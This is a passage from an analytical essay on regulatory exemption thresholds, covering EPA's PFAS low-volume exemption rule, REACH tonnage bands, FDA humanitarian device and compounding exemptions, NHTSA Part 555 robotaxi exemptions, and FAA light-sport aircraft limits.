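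EPA first tried persuasion, asking companies in 2016 to give up exemptions for 82 long-chain PFAS. They withdrew more than half. In July 2021 it extended the request to all the remaining PFAS exemptions, in a programme that EPA (2021) described as a way to stop production that had never gone through full review. But eleven months later, companies had withdrawn less than 3% of the exemptions, and EDF pointed out that EPA imposed no penalty for keeping one and had not revoked any. By April 2024 the number withdrawn had reached 56, or roughly 9% of 600. The environmental law group Earthjustice petitioned EPA to revoke the exemptions (*Petition to revoke low-volume and low-release & low-exposure exemptions*).

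### The December 2024 rule

In April 2021, EPA announced that it expected to refuse new exemptions for PFAS. It then reviewed eight applications and found them all ineligible, either because it identified risks or because it could not finish the assessment in 30 days. The December 2024 rule, which took effect in January 2025, made this practice binding.

First, no PFAS can qualify. EPA defines PFAS by chemical structure, so an official can apply the exclusion without judging toxicity. The definition covers fluoropolymers (plastics built from fluorinated units) but not substances with only one fluorinated carbon atom, which are less likely to persist. A chemical is also ineligible if its expected impurities or breakdown products are PFAS.

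Second, the rule excludes other persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic chemicals (harmful substances that last in the environment and build up in living things) where EPA anticipates releases and potentially unreasonable exposures. EPA still has to examine each case and expects to refuse most, but it would generally approve a chemical that a semiconductor factory uses in a closed system with no significant exposure and safe disposal.

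Third, the rule requires companies to wait for EPA's approval before beginning production, however long that takes. Previously, they could begin after 30 days if EPA had not responded.

Companies and trade associations objected that PFAS vary too much to treat as one group, and that EPA had no scientific evidence of risk to justify excluding them all. EPA agreed that the family is broad and that regulators should generally assess its members individually or in smaller groups, but replied that the exclusion was procedural. To grant an exemption, EPA must find that the chemical will not present an unreasonable risk, and for most PFAS there are too few data to reach that finding in 30 days. A company can still seek approval through the full 90-day review.

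EPA excluded PFAS because it could not tell quickly enough which ones were dangerous, whereas class exclusions in toxicology rest on evidence that a class is unusually potent. The objection would carry more weight if the rule banned PFAS, but it only requires them to go through full review. A company with a harmless PFAS still faces a real delay, particularly if the review overruns. The same argument would also eliminate most of the exemption if EPA applied it to every new chemical that lacks data.

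The rule left existing exemptions in place. EPA can still revoke them case by case, and it promised to consider the needs of semiconductor makers, electric vehicle makers and national defence. A company that obtained a PFAS exemption before the policy changed can therefore keep producing its chemical, while a competitor with a similar new chemical must go through full review.

### Proposals and changes since 2025

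When a regulator's silence does not count as approval, any shortage of reviewers directly delays production. EPA (2025) announced in August 2025 that it had increased the risk assessments it completed for low volume exemptions from 15 to 53 a month and cut the backlog of applications older than 30 days by more than 23%. These figures measure speed, not how many hazards the faster assessments caught or missed.

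A House discussion draft of January 2026 would go further by letting EPA exempt a new chemical if another member country of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development had approved the activity. It would also confine reviews to the uses the company names, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *House Releases Discussion Draft Of Legislation To Modernize TSCA* (2026). Confining reviews this way would matter most for chemicals later put to a different use, which current reviews must try to foresee.

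At the House hearing, industry witnesses argued that delay was driving innovation abroad. One testified that premanufacture notices had fallen from 593 in 2015 to 154 in 2025. Another, from the American Chemistry Council, testified that more than 80% of active reviews had passed the 90-day deadline and 60% had been pending for over a year. Tracey Woodruff, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, answered that the draft would make it harder for EPA to get the data it needs, and cited the exemptions for more than 600 PFAS. Mondaq's *House Subcommittee Holds Hearing On Legislation To Modernize TSCA* (2026) reports this testimony. The figures on overdue reviews are strong evidence that the full review is slow, but the fall in notices could have causes other than delay.

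The Senate's environment committee held a hearing on its own draft in March. A semiconductor industry representative stressed that his members use small volumes and asked for reviews that reflect actual exposure. Michal Freedhoff, who ran EPA's chemicals office when it wrote the 2024 rule, said that about a quarter of EPA's staff had left in a year. She said the agency could not carry out reforms without more resources, according to National Law Review's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review* (2026). The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026) reports that more than 30 scientists, health professionals and campaigners urged the Senate in August not to weaken the law.

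The exemption had not changed by mid-July 2026. The eCFR text still set the limit at 10,000 kilograms, excluded PFAS and required EPA's approval before production. In late November, the law firm Bergeson & Campbell's *Recent Federal Developments For November 2026* (2026) still described TSCA legislation as a prospect.

### Graded duties in the European Union

REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation of 2006, requires a company to register a substance once it makes or imports one tonne a year. The company must supply more data as its tonnage grows.

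| Tonnes a year, per company | Main data added at this step |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Physical properties, skin and eye irritation, skin allergy, a mutation test in bacteria, short-term tests on water fleas and algae |
| 10 to 100 | A 28-day animal study, screening for reproductive harm, a short-term fish test, and a chemical safety report |
| 100 to 1,000 | A 90-day animal study, a study of prenatal development, long-term aquatic tests, accumulation in fish |
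| 1,000 or more | Further reproductive studies, long-term tests on sediment organisms and, in some cases, a cancer study |

The earlier European rules had a much lower threshold. They required companies to notify regulators of a new substance, with some test data, from 10 kilograms a year. But those rules applied only to substances that came on the market after September 1981. About 100,000 older substances, which made up nearly all the chemicals in use by volume, needed no comparable testing. The European Commission argued in a 2001 white paper that this gave companies a reason to keep using old, untested chemicals instead of developing new ones.

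REACH put old and new substances under the same rules. The EU raised the threshold for new substances from 10 kilograms to one tonne in exchange for data on old ones, which companies registered in stages up to 2018, generally starting with the largest tonnages. Applying the 10-kilogram threshold to everything would have brought in a huge number of substances with little exposure. Whether the exchange reduced overall risk depends on how many dangerous new chemicals stay below one tonne, and nobody collects registration data on those.

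Graded steps also improve on a single threshold because each test can have its own break-even point. In the earlier example, a $1 million review prevented 40% of an expected harm of $50 a unit and paid for itself at 50,000 units. Suppose that review combines a $50,000 set of basic tests that prevents 10% of the harm with a $950,000 long-term study that prevents the other 30%. The basic tests pay for themselves at 10,000 units and the long-term study at about 63,000. A single threshold at 50,000 units would exempt products between 10,000 and 50,000 units from basic tests that are worth their cost, and would require the long-term study for products between 50,000 and 63,000 units, where it costs more than the harm it prevents. Each graded step is also smaller, so a company loses less by growing past it.

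The weakness is that companies must test for slow or cumulative harm only at higher tonnages. At five tonnes a year, a company must test whether a substance causes mutations in bacteria but not whether it harms animals over 90 days or accumulates in fish. REACH requires companies to assess whether a substance is persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic only at 10 tonnes a year or more, even though these properties make tonnage a misleading guide to risk.

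The American and European systems also make different demands on small producers. The American threshold is ten times higher, but EPA still reviews chemicals below it. A company that makes 500 kilograms of a new chemical must submit it for that review in the United States but need not register it in the EU, although other EU duties such as hazard labelling still apply. At five tonnes, a European company must supply basic test results, while an American company need supply only what it already knows. Before production begins, however, the European Chemicals Agency mainly checks that the registration is complete, whereas EPA has to judge the risk.

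### Nanomaterials

Nanomaterials have at least one dimension of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Ordinary tonnage thresholds are based on mass, for nanomaterials as for any other substance, but a nanomaterial's effects can depend on the number of particles and their total surface area, since reactions with living tissue take place on the surface.

Breaking a particle 1,000 nanometres across into particles 10 nanometres across produces a million particles with the same total mass but 100 times the surface area. If harm depended on surface area alone, 100 kilograms of the smaller particles would be as harmful as 10,000 kilograms of the larger ones. In real materials, shape, coating and solubility also matter. A single lower threshold in kilograms for all nanomaterials would therefore be too strict for some and too lenient for others.

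The EU kept its tonnage bands but changed the data that companies must supply. Since January 2020, its 2018 amendment to REACH has required companies to describe the nanoforms they register, including their particle size, shape, surface area and surface treatment, and to provide safety information relevant to those forms. To qualify as a nanoform, at least half of a material's particles, by number rather than weight, must have a nanoscale dimension. The amendment also adapts some tests. For example, companies must normally test acute toxicity by inhalation instead of by mouth, unless people are unlikely to inhale the material.

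The one-tonne threshold for registration still applies to the combined tonnage of a substance's ordinary forms and nanoforms. A company that makes 50 tonnes of an ordinary powder and 200 kilograms of its nanoform must supply data on both, but a company that makes only the 200 kilograms does not have to register. The amendment therefore improves the information on nanoforms of registered substances but does not require small specialist producers to register.

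In the United States, EPA originally proposed that companies report a nanomaterial's thickness, ratio of length to width, and number of layers or walls under the 2024 rule. It dropped these requirements because it expected them to apply to only a narrow group of materials. EPA can still set conditions for individual nanomaterials after a full notice. It did so in 2026 for two forms of graphene oxide, a material made of very thin carbon-based sheets, because of concerns about lung damage. National Law Review's *EPA Proposes SNUR for Graphene Oxide (P-25-29 and P-25-30)* (2026) reports that EPA's order prohibits releases of either form to water. The order restricts one form to processes that leave nothing for people to inhale. It caps annual production of the other and requires respirators wherever workers might inhale it.

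## Caps on the number of patients or vehicles

A count cap is an exemption that applies below a set number of people or products, such as patients with a disease or vehicles a company sells in a year. In the United States, a company can sell a medical device for a disease that affects no more than 8,000 people a year without proving that the device works. With the regulator's permission, a car maker can sell up to 2,500 vehicles a year that do not meet federal safety standards.

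Legislators have two reasons for count caps. The first is that a product with few users can do only limited harm in total, even if each user runs a considerable risk. This holds only if there is some upper limit on the harm per user. The second is that a product with few buyers cannot earn back the cost of a full review, so the choice is between a less thoroughly reviewed product and no product. This reasoning assumes that sales are too small to pay for the review and that the product is better than nothing.

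The two arguments lead to different caps. Suppose a clinical trial of a device costs $20 million, the expected harm is $10,000 per patient, and the trial would prevent 40% of it. The trial then prevents $4,000 of harm per patient, so by the break-even formula it is worth its cost if the device will treat at least 5,000 patients. If the company earns $1,000 per patient after production costs, it needs 20,000 patients to pay for the trial. The harm argument therefore supports a cap of 5,000 patients, and the market argument supports a cap of 20,000.

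The two figures also depend on different facts. If the expected harm is $50,000 per patient, the harm argument supports a cap of only 1,000, but the market figure stays at 20,000. If the company can charge more and earn $10,000 per patient, the market figure falls to 2,000 and the harm figure does not change.

In the original example, when a device would serve between 5,000 and 20,000 patients, the trial is worth running but no company will pay for it. The regulator can let patients have the device untested or refuse the exemption and leave them without it. A government can also help pay for the trial, as the United States does through tax credits for orphan drugs, which treat diseases that affect fewer than 200,000 Americans.

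Neither argument protects the individual user, any more than a tonnage limit does, so the American exemption for rare-disease devices adds other safeguards.

### The humanitarian device exemption

The maker of a new high-risk device, such as a heart implant, normally has to give the FDA reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. The Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990 created the humanitarian device exemption, which waives the requirement to prove effectiveness. The maker must instead show that the device does not expose patients to an unreasonable or significant risk, and that its probable benefit outweighs the risk of harm, taking other available treatments into account. The maker must also show that no comparable approved device is available and that it could not bring the device to market without the exemption.

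This test follows from the market argument. If patients would otherwise have no device, the regulator needs to know whether they are likely to be better off with this one, which takes less evidence than measuring how well it works. A maker might submit laboratory tests, animal studies and results from a few dozen patients.

The FDA counts the people in the United States who are affected by the disease each year, rather than the devices sold, so a company cannot qualify by selling only a few units of a device for a common disease. It also cannot qualify by picking out a small group of patients with a common disease, unless it can show a medical reason why the device would not suit the others. For a diagnostic device, the FDA counts the people who would be tested. A test for a very rare disease can fail to qualify if doctors would have to test 50,000 people to find the few who have it.

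A company generally may not charge more for an exempt device than it costs to develop, make and distribute. If the price is above $250, an independent accountant or a responsible person at the company must confirm that it meets this rule. The limit discourages companies from using the exemption to avoid a trial they could afford, but it also gives them little reason to develop the device. Congress relaxed the limit in 2007 for devices intended for children, and in 2012 for many devices that treat diseases seldom or never found in children. Each year, companies may profit from as many of these devices as are needed to treat 8,000 people, and must sell any more at cost.

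Before doctors at a hospital use an exempt device, an institutional review board, which normally oversees research on patients, must approve its use there. Since 2017, another suitable local committee can approve it instead. In an emergency, doctors can use the device without approval. This review gives patients some protection that a cap on numbers cannot, although the committee has no more evidence of effectiveness than the FDA had.

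### From 4,000 to 8,000 patients

The original limit was fewer than 4,000 patients a year. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 raised it to no more than 8,000. Supporters made two market arguments, that the old limit had attracted few manufacturers and that it had shut out patients whose diseases were only slightly more common. The statute contains no calculation for either number. Doubling the limit also doubled the number of people who could receive any one ineffective device in a year.

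Even with an annual limit, the number of people with an implant can grow from year to year, just as persistent chemicals accumulate. If 8,000 new patients receive a device each year, and all of them survive and keep it, 80,000 people will have it after ten years.

In 2005 the FDA allowed a brain stent called Wingspan under the exemption, without proof of effectiveness, to hold open narrowed arteries in patients who kept having strokes despite medication. A randomised trial, SAMMPRIS, compared stenting plus intensive medical treatment with medical treatment alone. It stopped enrolling patients in 2011, after 451 had joined, because the stent group was doing worse. Within 30 days, 14.7% of the patients with stents had suffered a stroke or died, against 5.8% of the others. The trial included patients whose disease was less resistant to treatment than the exemption required, so it did not settle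 whether stenting was worse for everyone who was eligible. In 2012 the FDA kept the stent on the market but restricted it to a narrower group.

In this case the probable benefit poorly predicted the actual effect. The trial also needed only a few hundred patients. A disease with 8,000 new cases a year may be common enough for a randomised trial, in which case the main obstacle is money, which a public grant could supply.

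### Vehicle exemptions under Part 555

US safety standards specify what a vehicle must have and how it must perform, from its brakes to its mirrors. Part 555 lets NHTSA exempt vehicles from particular standards for a limited time. A manufacturer can apply on any of four grounds, which NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* sets out. The EU has separate approval routes for small series and for single vehicles.

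| Ground | What the maker must show | Numerical limit | Longest period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic hardship | Compliance would cause substantial hardship, and the maker has tried in good faith to comply | The maker built no more than 10,000 vehicles in the previous year | 3 years |
| New safety feature | The exemption would help to develop or test the feature, which is at least as safe as what the standard requires | 2,500 exempt vehicles a year | 2 years |
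| Low-emission vehicle | The exemption would help to develop or test the vehicle and would not unreasonably reduce its safety | 2,500 exempt vehicles a year | 2 years |
| Equal overall safety | The vehicle as a whole is at least as safe as vehicles that comply | 2,500 exempt vehicles a year | 2 years |

The hardship ground is based on the market argument, so its limit applies to all the vehicles a maker builds. The maker must also document its finances, including three years of accounts, the cost of changing each non-compliant part and the effect on the vehicle's price. The other grounds are open to companies of any size, and their limit applies only to the exempt vehicles, as the harm argument would suggest. Oddly, a small maker that proves hardship could in principle sell several thousand exempt vehicles a year, while a large maker that proves its vehicle is as safe as any other can sell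 no more than 2,500.

A maker shows equal overall safety by comparing whole vehicles, so it can offset a missing feature with a gain elsewhere. For instance, a car without a human driver does not need a clear windscreen for steering, but its sensors must still work in rain and frost. The maker has to give a detailed analysis of how the vehicle reaches the same level of safety without meeting each standard.

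NHTSA publishes every application, invites comments and gives its reasons for the decision. It must also find that the exemption is in the public interest, and it can attach conditions. It can end or change an exemption that no longer serves the public interest, or that the maker obtained with false or misleading information, and anyone may petition it to do so. To renew an exemption, the maker must file a new application, but if it files at least 60 days before the exemption expires, it can keep producing vehicles until NHTSA decides.

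The time limit applies to production, so vehicles already built can stay on the road for their whole working life under the conditions of the grant. A company that renewed its exemption for ten years could therefore put 25,000 exempt vehicles on the road.

### Nuro and Cruise

Part 555 became important to driverless-car companies because many of the standards are written for vehicles with a person behind a steering wheel. Nuro, a Californian company, received the first exemption for a driverless vehicle in February 2020. Its R2X was a small electric delivery van with no room for people. NHTSA classed it as a low-speed vehicle, a category with few standards. Nuro asked to omit the mirrors and the ordinary windscreen, and to depart from the rules for the rear-view camera display. NHTSA allowed 2,500 vans a year for two years under the low-emission ground. The argument that the exemption would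 do little harm was fairly strong, because the van travelled at no more than 25 miles per hour and carried no one.

General Motors and its driverless-car subsidiary Cruise applied in February 2022 for an exemption for the Origin, a passenger vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA invited comments that summer but did not reach a decision. In October 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, and then dragged her along the road. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the companies withdrew the application in 2024.

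The car in that crash was a modified Chevrolet Bolt with ordinary controls. It did not need an exemption, so the cap of 2,500 did not apply to it.

### The Zoox grant

Zoox, which Amazon owns, makes a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals. In 2022 it certified that the vehicle met every standard, and NHTSA began investigating whether that was true. The investigation ended when NHTSA granted an exemption for demonstration vehicles, and Just Auto reported that Zoox had to remove or cover any claim that they met all the standards. Under the exemption, Zoox also could not charge fares.

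On 30 July 2026, NHTSA granted Zoox a Part 555 exemption on the ground of equal overall safety. It was the first such exemption for a passenger vehicle without manual controls, according to Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*. Zoox may produce up to 2,500 vehicles a year for commercial use until 31 July 2028. NHTSA's *Notice of grant of application for temporary exemption* (2026) exempts them from parts of eight standards:

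- windscreen defrosting and defogging (No. 103)
- windscreen wiping and washing (No. 104)
- lamps and reflectors (No. 108)
- rear visibility (No. 111)
- brakes on light vehicles (No. 135)
- protection of occupants who strike the interior (No. 201)
- window glass (No. 205)
- protection of occupants in a crash (No. 208)

The operating conditions appear in a separate document, an operational authorisation, which NHTSA can update without reopening the exemption. According to Baker Donelson, the first set of conditions says that trained remote assistants must be available at all times, the vehicles may not run in bad weather, and children under eight may not travel alone. Zoox must tell NHTSA about major software and hardware releases, and report each month on events such as lane departures and traffic citations. NHTSA can suspend or revoke the authorisation, and Zoox must be able to stop the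 whole fleet if the agency identifies an imminent danger.

These conditions limit exposure more directly than a cap on numbers. A robotaxi that drives all day in heavy traffic creates more risk than one that runs for a few hours on quiet streets, but a cap counts each as one vehicle. If Zoox's record is good, NHTSA can let it operate in more places or in worse weather, but not build more than 2,500 exempt vehicles a year, because Congress set that limit. Zoox also needs permission from the states, and the law firm Hunton notes that California requires several permits.

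The cap covers only driverless cars that don't meet existing vehicle standards. Transport Topics' *Amazon's Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis* explains that Zoox needed permission because its vehicles lack a steering wheel and pedals, unlike the current fleet of its larger rival Waymo. A company that installs a driving system in a car that meets the standards can deploy as many as the states allow. If the main danger comes from mistakes by the driving system, the number of vehicles without conventional controls is a poor measure of that danger.

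### The proposal to allow 90,000

Congress has for years considered raising the cap. A 2017 House bill would have let each manufacturer sell up to 100,000 exempt vehicles in a 12-month period, Automotive Fleet reported. The version the House passed that September would have raised the cap to that level in stages, starting at 25,000, but the Senate never passed it.

The figure of 90,000 comes from a draft of the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, which a House subcommittee discussed in January 2026. Brooks (2026), director of the Center for Auto Safety, an American consumer group, testified against Section 9 of the draft. According to his testimony, the section would have raised the cap from 2,500 to 90,000, allowed exemptions of up to five years, and automatically approved any application that NHTSA did not decide within a year.

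The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Legislative Markup on February 10, 2026* (2026) places the changes to the exemption process in this bill, H.R. 7389, which is separate from the better-known SELF DRIVE Act, H.R. 7390. The SELF DRIVE Act would let makers leave out manual controls in certain driverless vehicles and require them to keep a "safety case", a documented argument that the vehicle is safe. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reported that an industry group representing Waymo and carmakers supported the SELF DRIVE Act and that unions opposed it.

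The higher cap appears to have been removed from H.R. 7389 in May. The contents list of the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7389* (2026) has no section on general exemptions. The committee approved an amended bill 48 to 1, according to Fleet Maintenance's *House committee advances Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, which includes R2R provisions*. Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* says the approved bill contained no major provisions on autonomous vehicles. After the Zoox grant, Baker Donelson wrote that the wider effort in Congress appeared to have stalled, and the cap was still 2,500.

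### Arguments for and against a higher cap

If an exempt vehicle is as safe as those that meet the standards, replacing an ordinary car with it adds no harm, so the harm argument doesn't justify stopping at 2,500. If the vehicle is safer, the cap leads to more deaths. A low cap also makes it hard to recover the cost of designing a new vehicle and building a factory for it. According to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), manufacturers have long regarded the exemption process as a roadblock. Hunton considers it useful for proving a concept but hard to scale up.

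The strength of this case depends on how well anyone can know that the vehicle is equally safe before it has driven far. The death rate on American roads is about 1.2 per 100 million vehicle miles. Suppose each robotaxi drives 50,000 miles a year. A fleet of 5,000, the most that Zoox can build in two years, would drive 250 million miles a year, with three expected deaths at the average rate. A fleet of 90,000 would drive 4.5 billion miles, with 54 expected deaths. If NHTSA had wrongly accepted a vehicle that was twice as dangerous as average, there would be three extra deaths a year with the smaller fleet and 54 with the larger one. If the higher cap applied to each of five years, the fleet could reach 450,000 and the error could cause 270 extra deaths a year.

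A larger fleet also produces evidence faster, which matters more for confirming a modest safety improvement than for checking that a vehicle is no more dangerous than average. If the fleet of 5,000 drove for a year without a death, NHTSA could be about 95% confident that the vehicle was no more dangerous than average, because at the average rate the chance of no deaths would be only 5%. Researchers would need about 12 billion miles of driving to have an 80% chance of confirming that a vehicle causes 20% fewer deaths than average. That would take 5,000 vehicles 48 years, and 90,000 vehicles less than three. Injuries and minor crashes are much more frequent than deaths, so researchers can learn from them sooner, but a driving system that avoids minor crashes may not avoid fatal ones to the same degree.

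Driverless vehicles of one model also share the same software, so a faulty update can affect a whole fleet on the same day, whereas a human driver's mistake does not spread to other cars. Transport Topics mentions that Zoox had recently recalled its software over how its vehicles handled heavy smoke. A cap limits the damage until someone notices the fault, after which the ability to stop every vehicle limits it.

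Brooks objects that the draft would put many more vehicles on the road that cannot meet federal standards, and that the automatic approval would apply even if a maker had not shown equal safety. The second objection is more serious because supporters of a higher cap rely on NHTSA's finding that the vehicle is equally safe, and automatic approval would allow the larger number without that finding. General Motors and Cruise had waited more than a year and a half for a decision on the Origin when the San Francisco crash occurred. If a one-year deadline had run from their application, they would already have had approval.

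Delay is still a problem, since a regulator that never answers has in effect refused. Hiring more reviewers, or requiring the regulator to explain late decisions publicly, would address it without approving vehicles the regulator hasn't examined. The cap could also rise in stages, as in the 2017 bill. If each increase depended on the crash record of the vehicles already in use, the regulator could keep the early fleet small and still allow more vehicles of a successful design.

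### Rewriting the standards

NHTSA can also remove the need for an exemption by changing the standards themselves. When it announced the Zoox grant in *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, NHTSA listed the standards it is revising and said that afterwards "individual vehicle exemptions may no longer be necessary". Of the eight standards in the Zoox exemption, it has proposed changes to three (defrosting, wiping and brakes) and announced that it intends to revise four others (lamps, rear visibility and the two kinds of occupant protection). The eighth, on window glass, is not on the list.

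Once a vehicle complies with the revised standards, the cap of 2,500 no longer applies to it. This is reasonable when the old rule required equipment for a human driver, such as wipers, and the vehicle has no driver. But the conditions that NHTSA attached to Zoox's exemption, such as the monthly reports and the weather limits, would also not apply to new vehicles built to the revised standards, unless another rule imposed them.

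Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that NHTSA is preparing rules on how driverless vehicles behave in traffic, partly in response to mishaps. The agency is also funding a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for the first performance standards. If it finishes revising the equipment standards before the performance standards are ready, companies will be able to sell any number of vehicles without manual controls while no federal standard covers how well those vehicles drive.

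NHTSA has made exemptions easier to use. An interim rule of July 2026 lets it exempt vehicles built before it grants the exemption, whereas earlier exemptions covered only vehicles built afterwards. A company can now build vehicles while it waits for a decision, but it may be unable to sell them if NHTSA denies the exemption.

### Pharmacy compounding and the 2012 meningitis outbreak

Pharmacists compound a medicine when no approved product meets a patient's needs, for instance because a child needs a liquid version of a tablet or a patient is allergic to a dye. Nobody could run a clinical trial for each preparation, so Section 503A of the US drug law, which Congress added in 1997, exempts compounded medicines from FDA approval and from the manufacturing standards that apply to drug factories. The pharmacy must normally have a prescription for an identified patient.

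Both arguments for a count cap are strongest when there is one patient. A mistake can hurt only that person, and no company could recover the cost of a review from a single sale. But the law does not limit how many prescriptions a pharmacy may fill. It relies on individual prescriptions to keep the scale small. Its one limit related to scale bars pharmacies in states without an agreement with the FDA from sending more than 5% of their prescriptions out of state, but the FDA has generally not enforced it.

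The New England Compounding Center, a pharmacy in Massachusetts, made injectable steroids in batches of thousands of vials and shipped them to clinics across the country. Some of its orders listed invented patient names. In 2012, clinics in 23 states injected about 14,000 patients with steroids from three batches contaminated with fungus. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted 753 infections, many of them meningitis, and 64 deaths. The FDA had sent the company a warning letter in 2006, but states were mainly responsible for regulating pharmacies. The FDA's powers were also uncertain, because the Supreme Court had struck down part of Section 503A in 2002 and lower courts disagreed about whether the rest was still valid.

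When a medicine is made in batches, one mistake puts everyone who receives the batch at risk, even if each patient has a separate prescription. Congress responded with the Drug Quality and Security Act of 2013. It restored Section 503A without the part the court had struck down, and created a second category, called outsourcing facilities, which may supply hospitals and clinics without a prescription for each patient. In return, they must follow the manufacturing standards for drug factories, accept FDA inspections, and report what they make and any serious side effects. They still do not need FDA approval for each medicine.

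The 2013 law replaced an all-or-nothing exemption with intermediate duties for larger producers. But registering as an outsourcing facility is voluntary, and a pharmacy of any size can stay under the lighter rules if it has a prescription for each patient.

### Semaglutide during and after the shortage

Semaglutide, the active ingredient in Novo Nordisk's diabetes medicine Ozempic and its weight-loss medicine Wegovy, was on the FDA's shortage list from 2022 to February 2025. The law normally restricts compounded copies of medicines on the market, but it loosens the restriction during a shortage because patients may have no other source. Telehealth companies connected patients with prescribers online, and pharmacies filled and mailed the prescriptions. Novo Nordisk, which has a commercial interest in the figure, estimated in 2025 that about a million Americans were taking compounded versions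 of medicines of this type.

As Congress intended, the exemption supplied patients while the manufacturer could not. It also exposed a very large number of people to products that nobody had reviewed before sale. The approved products came in pre-set pens, but many compounded versions came in vials, so patients had to measure their own doses. In 2024 the FDA warned that some patients had taken 5 to 20 times the intended dose. The agency cannot easily tell how common such problems are, because ordinary compounding pharmacies do not have to report side effects to it.

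In February 2025, the FDA declared the shortage over. It delayed enforcing the restriction on copies until 22 April for pharmacies and 22 May for outsourcing facilities. Section 503A forbids pharmacies from making near-copies of a commercially available medicine "regularly or in inordinate amounts". In 2018 guidance, the FDA said it did not intend to act against a pharmacy that filled no more than four prescriptions for a given near-copy in a calendar month.

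Unlike the statute, this guideline counts prescriptions across patients. But it applies to each pharmacy separately, so 1,000 pharmacies could together fill 4,000 prescriptions a month without exceeding it. It also applies only to near-copies, which exclude any preparation with a change that the prescriber has decided will make a significant difference to that patient. After the shortage, some companies continued to sell semaglutide in unusual doses or with added vitamin B12 and described it as personalised. Some patients do need a different dose or formula, but when a company offers the same change to thousands of customers, prescribers are unlikely to have found an individual need in every case.

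In September 2025, the FDA sent warning letters to dozens of companies over advertisements for compounded weight-loss medicines, including claims that these were the same as the approved products. It also tightened checks on imports of the medicines' active ingredients. In early February 2026, the telehealth company Hims & Hers launched a compounded semaglutide pill. Within a day or so, the FDA announced that it planned to restrict the supply of ingredients for mass-marketed compounded weight-loss medicines, and the company withdrew the pill.

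If the FDA controls the ingredient, it doesn't have to judge each prescription. Thousands of prescribers can each record a reason for a change, and an inspector would have to check those records one by one. Far fewer companies supply semaglutide in bulk, and the quantity they ship shows how many patients the pharmacies are treating in total. But restricting the ingredient can also cut off pharmacies that use it for patients with a genuine individual need, unless the FDA leaves them a small supply.

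## Weight, speed and power limits

A physical capability limit exempts a product whose weight, speed, power or similar property is below a set value. It restricts what each unit can do, while tonnage limits and count caps restrict the quantity of a product. Part 555 caps the number of exempt vehicles a maker may sell, whether they are slow delivery vans or robotaxis. An American company may sell any number of light-sport aircraft, but each one must meet limits on speed and seating.

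In the break-even formula, quantity limits reduce N, the units of exposure, while capability limits reduce h, the expected harm per unit. If a weight or speed limit cut h from $50 to 50 cents in the original example, the break-even point would rise from 50,000 units to 5 million. Such a limit still doesn't cap total harm, because a product that looks harmless can sell ten million units.

The exemption makes sense only if the limited property determines the worst harm one unit can do, and if designers do not give up safety to stay below the limit. Physics supports the first premise in many cases, because doubling a moving object's weight doubles its energy, and doubling its speed quadruples it. An inspector can also check a finished product with a scale or a speed test, without forecasting its sales.

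### Light-sport aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) normally requires an aircraft maker to hold a type certificate, which approves the design, and a production certificate, which approves the maker's ability to build copies of it. Makers of light-sport aircraft need neither. Instead, as DLA Piper's *FAA issues final MOSAIC rule* (2025) explains, they sign a statement of compliance declaring that the aircraft meets consensus standards. A committee of manufacturers, pilots and other interested parties writes these standards, and the FAA accepts them. Each aircraft still needs an airworthiness certificate before it flies.

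The category dates from 2004. According to the FAA's *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification* (2023), an aircraft could weigh at most 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms) at take-off, or 1,430 pounds if it operated on water. It could have at most two seats, a top speed of 120 knots in level flight and a stalling speed of 45 knots. The FAA had first proposed lower weight and speed limits, and raised them after about 5,000 public comments, according to AVweb's *…Aircraft A Little Faster, A Little Heavier*.

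The FAA placed light-sport aircraft between amateur-built aircraft, which do not have to meet any design standard, and ordinary small aircraft, which can carry up to 19 people and must meet strict standards. A crash of a two-seat aircraft kills fewer people, so the agency accepted less assurance about its design. By January 2023, makers had produced 5,321 light-sport aircraft of more than 200 models.

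The declarations were less reliable than the FAA had expected. In 2010 it assessed 14 manufacturers and found that most of the facilities it visited could not fully show that their aircraft met the standards. Buyers had been relying on declarations that manufacturers could not fully support, though this does not prove that the aircraft were dangerous. The FAA began regular audits, and in 2023 it proposed compulsory training for the employees who sign the declarations.

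### How the weight limit affected design

A designer who has to keep an aircraft under 1,320 pounds must offset the weight of any safety equipment by reducing the weight allowed for the structure, fuel or people on board. The FAA concluded that the limit had prevented makers from fitting many improvements, including whole-aircraft parachutes, airbags, stronger landing gear, cabins that protect people better in a crash, and stall-resistant airframes. Light aircraft are also harder to control in gusts, which adds to the pilot's work. AVweb's *MOSAIC Expands Sport Pilot Privileges, LSA Criteria* described the resulting fleet as small and sometimes flimsy.

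The FAA granted eleven exemptions from the weight limit, the largest for an aircraft of up to 1,850 pounds, because the extra weight allowed for safety features. The premise that designers would not trade safety for weight had proved wrong, although no maker had done anything improper.

### From weight to stalling speed

The rule that the FAA published in July 2025, known as MOSAIC, abolished the weight limit and relies mainly on stalling speed. An aircraft stalls when it flies too slowly for its wings to hold it up, so its stalling speed determines how slowly the pilot can land. For an aircraft of weight W, the stalling speed is

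V = √(2W/(ρ·S·C)),

where ρ is the density of the air, S is the area of the wings and C is the greatest lift that their shape and flaps can produce. A designer who adds a parachute can therefore keep the same stalling speed by enlarging the wings or improving the flaps. Under a weight limit, the designer had to remove something.

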